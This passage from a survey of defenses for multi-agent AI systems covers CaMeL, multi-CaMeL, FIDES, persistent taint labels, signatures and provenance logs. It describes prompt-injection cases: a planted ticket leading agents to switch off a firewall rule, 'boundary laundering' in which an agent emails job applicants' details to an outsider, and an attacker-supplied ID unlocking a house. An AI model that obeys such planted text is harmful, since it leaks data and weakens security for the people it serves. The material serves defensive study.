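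Nothing in the paper's appendix on memory would restore the older link. For each log entry, SEAgent stores the content and its immediate source, and it later restores only a single arrow from that source to the agent, not how the source obtained the content. Each agent also has its own log, so the deployment agent's log wouldn't mention the ticket. The ticket's label is therefore lost, and the runbook page has only the fixed label of its storage location.

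The appendix includes a proof that the memory adds no new kinds of attack. The proof treats a poisoned page as an ordinary attack through a tool result or a database, which a policy still has to catch. This works if the company labels its documentation as unfiltered, but fails if someone labels it as trusted because it belongs to the company, which would be an easy mistake.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to keep all untrusted text out of the agent's planning. CaMeL uses two language models, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. A planning model sees the user's request and writes a short program that sets out the steps. A quarantined model with no tools processes untrusted text, for example to find a date in an email. The software that runs the program tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, policies written as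 small functions check these tags and allow or deny the call.

Planted text can change a value in the program, but it can't add a step. This is a strong guarantee for a request such as "send the meeting notes to Bob". It suits the deployment agent less well, because the runbook tells the agent which steps to take, and CaMeL has to write the program before the planning model sees any of the runbook. If the program includes the step "switch off the rule if the runbook recommends it", a wrong line in the runbook can still trigger that step. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this branch steering and don't count it as a breach of CaMeL's guarantee. If the program leaves the step out, a wrong line can't trigger it, but the agent also can't follow a correct runbook that recommends it.

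Ji and colleagues object that an attacker can also exploit the values. In their demonstration, a homeowner asked an agent to let a daughter into the house, using the ID in a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access. But an attacker had added text with a different ID to the message, and the agent gave access to the attacker.

CaMeL's data policies can prevent this. For example, a policy could refuse to grant access when the ID came from a message that guests can edit. But somebody has to write that policy, and Ji and colleagues don't mention one in their account of the demonstration. The policy would also have refused the daughter's real ID, which was in the same message. The homeowner would then have had to confirm the ID, which is another endorsement.

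### When each agent is protected separately

CaMeL protects a single agent, but Peters-Gill and colleagues found that its guarantee doesn't extend to a team of agents. They connected three agents that each used CaMeL. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, summarised it, and asked a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the information to an outside email address.

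The coordinating agent and the database agent followed their original plans. But the coordinating agent included the summary in its message to the notification agent. The notification agent's planning model treated the whole message as its user's request and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the outsider.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. The customer's ticket in the running example gained authority in much the same way. The researchers also prove that, under mild assumptions, any team of two or more such agents has this weakness if even one tool returns untrusted data.

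Their solution, multi-CaMeL, divides each message between agents into an instruction and a set of sealed values. The software rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The sealed values keep their tags, and the receiving agent's planning model can't see their contents. Peters-Gill and colleagues compared the three set-ups on 949 attack cases per model:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
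|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past CaMeL in individual agents involved boundary laundering. The newest models resisted nearly every attack without protection, so the benchmark can't show how much multi-CaMeL adds for them. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's score doesn't mean it would resist attackers who adapt to it.

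On 112 tasks from another benchmark, giving each agent CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, these losses averaged 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most of the loss therefore comes from planning before reading, not from the stricter messages between agents.

These tests used no data policies and covered only agents that call one another directly during a task. In the running example, the documentation agent leaves a page in a shared store and never calls the deployment agent.

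### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, lets the planning model see some tool results as it works. It tracks the label of the model's context window. If a tool returns something that would make the context less trusted, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents.

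This allows fairly precise policies. For an agent that sends messages, a company could require that the decision to send and the choice of recipient be trusted, but allow the message itself to contain untrusted text from a web search.

When a plan depends on what a variable contains, the planning model can query an isolated model for an answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. That answer is still untrusted, but a policy may accept it because it carries only one bit, which makes the format a kind of automatic endorsement. As with typed handoffs, one bit can still cause harm. If the deployment agent's query is whether the runbook recommends switching off the rule, the answer "yes" leads to the same mistake as before.

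With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded when Costa and colleagues turned the policy checks off, so hiding text in variables wasn't enough by itself. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planning system when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1, because its context stayed trusted for longer. With the checks off, it completed 6.3% fewer tasks because of its extra complexity.

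### Labels that last

FIDES can also lose track of text between sessions. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes a test in which an agent saved a financial forecast to memory and a later session used it in a report. FIDES couldn't connect the report to the forecast because the first session had ended. The paper's own system, NeuroTaint, stores labels with the memory and did find the connection.

Other recent designs differ in how they handle saved files. When a new task begins, *Trident* treats everything written by earlier agent tasks as untrusted. *Kairos* gives a saved file the combined labels of everything the agent had read before writing it. The runbook would be untrusted in both systems, but in *Kairos* a page based only on trusted sources could stay trusted.

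*L3M* (2026) ties a label to a fingerprint of the file's contents. If someone swaps the contents, the fingerprint no longer matches and *L3M* gives the file the most restrictive label. It also adds the sender's labels to the receiver's whenever agents communicate, whether or not one of them manages the other. *SafeFlow* (2026) copies labels along messages and retrievals until an explicit rule removes them. A model may supply evidence for removing a label, but it can't remove the label itself.

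A label that outlasts sessions would have linked the firewall change to the customer's ticket. It would also make label creep worse, because documents could stay untrusted for years after an agent read one doubtful ticket. Systems with lasting labels will therefore need more endorsements, and people will have to spend more time making them.

### What a signature proves

Labels don't help if an attacker can change them. *MemLineage* (2026) criticises NeuroTaint because someone who can write to the memory store unnoticed can also relabel its entries. Digital signatures can prevent this. The signer's software combines a fingerprint of the text with a private key to produce the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The check fails if even one character of the text changes.

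A valid signature therefore proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this text. Signatures stopped the forged messages in Paul and Nandy's experiment. But a signed text can still be false, and the signature doesn't show whether anyone influenced its author, as the customer's ticket influenced the documentation agent. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) makes a similar point about tamper-evident memory, which can reveal that an entry has changed but not that its content is harmful.

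Signatures are more useful when they protect a record of where the text came from. The agent framework should create and sign that record, because an agent might leave out a source or repeat a false claim about one. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which one planted line defeated a simple provenance check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. The researchers fixed this by linking each result to the tool call that produced it, instead of relying on the origin stated in the result.

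### Finding everything that came from a bad page

When the company's engineers discover that the firewall rule is off, they need to find out why and what else the same mistake has affected. Shah and Kathrotia propose that the agent framework write a record every time text moves, such as when an agent reads a file, saves a memory, summarises its context or calls a tool. Each record contains fingerprints and labels for the input and output, plus a fingerprint of the previous record, which makes later changes detectable. The framework keeps the records where the agents can't alter them.

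Together, the records show what each text was derived from. From the firewall change, the engineers could follow them back through the runbook and the summary to the ticket. From the ticket, they could follow them forward to everything that might need repair:

| What came from the ticket | Repair |
|---|---|
| Ticket summary | Correct it |
| Runbook line | Restore the previous version |
| Test report | Discard it and repeat the test |
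| Memories that mention the workaround | Delete them |
| Firewall change | Switch the rule back on and examine the traffic that got in |

Shah and Kathrotia tested their records on 240 simulated runs, half of which contained a deliberate fault, such as a planted instruction or a lost restriction. The records identified the exact step where the fault began in 98.3% of the faulty runs, compared with 16.7% for a log of tool calls alone. Without the links between inputs and outputs, their system's rate fell to 48.3%. Writing a record typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond and about half a kilobyte. But the researchers chose the faults and designed the records to catch them, so the system would probably miss more faults in a real company.

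An agent framework can record only what passes through it, so *Agent-Warden* (2026) keeps records in the operating system. In one test, an agent started a script that wrote and renamed a file, which an unrelated program later read. The operating system's record linked the two programs, but the agent framework's log did not. However, the link lasts only while the operating system keeps its entry for that file in memory, so it might not last the three weeks in the running example.

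The forward search usually finds too much, because it includes everything an agent wrote after reading the bad page, even text the page didn't affect. Engineers could narrow the list by running the agent again without the page, as in the counterfactual test, but they may not have time during an incident.

Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *Intermediate Artifacts as First-Class Citizens*, suggest storing the links with the working documents and marking each document as current or replaced. In their example, a team writing a policy memo learns that its proposal must not increase spending in the first year. The team updates its list of criteria, and the system regenerates the plan, the recommendation and the memo but leaves the unaffected evidence alone. Similarly, correcting the ticket summary could prompt the company's system to revise the runbook and repeat the test. Rosen and Rosen propose this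 as a way to organise data and don't claim that it makes the models smarter.

Restoring the documents may not be enough, because a model server often caches its earlier computations to avoid processing the same text twice. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which an agent abandoned a line of work but the server kept the cache. The abandoned text was no longer in the request, yet it changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. Rebuilding the cache corrected all of them.

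Chen and colleagues found little research on repairing everything derived from a bad entry. They point out that an attack needs only one working path, while a recovery must address every place where the bad information could become active again. Suppose the engineers remove the runbook line but overlook a note about the workaround in the support agent's memory. The next time a customer complains about failed uploads, the support agent could put the workaround in its summary, and the documentation agent could add it to the runbook again.
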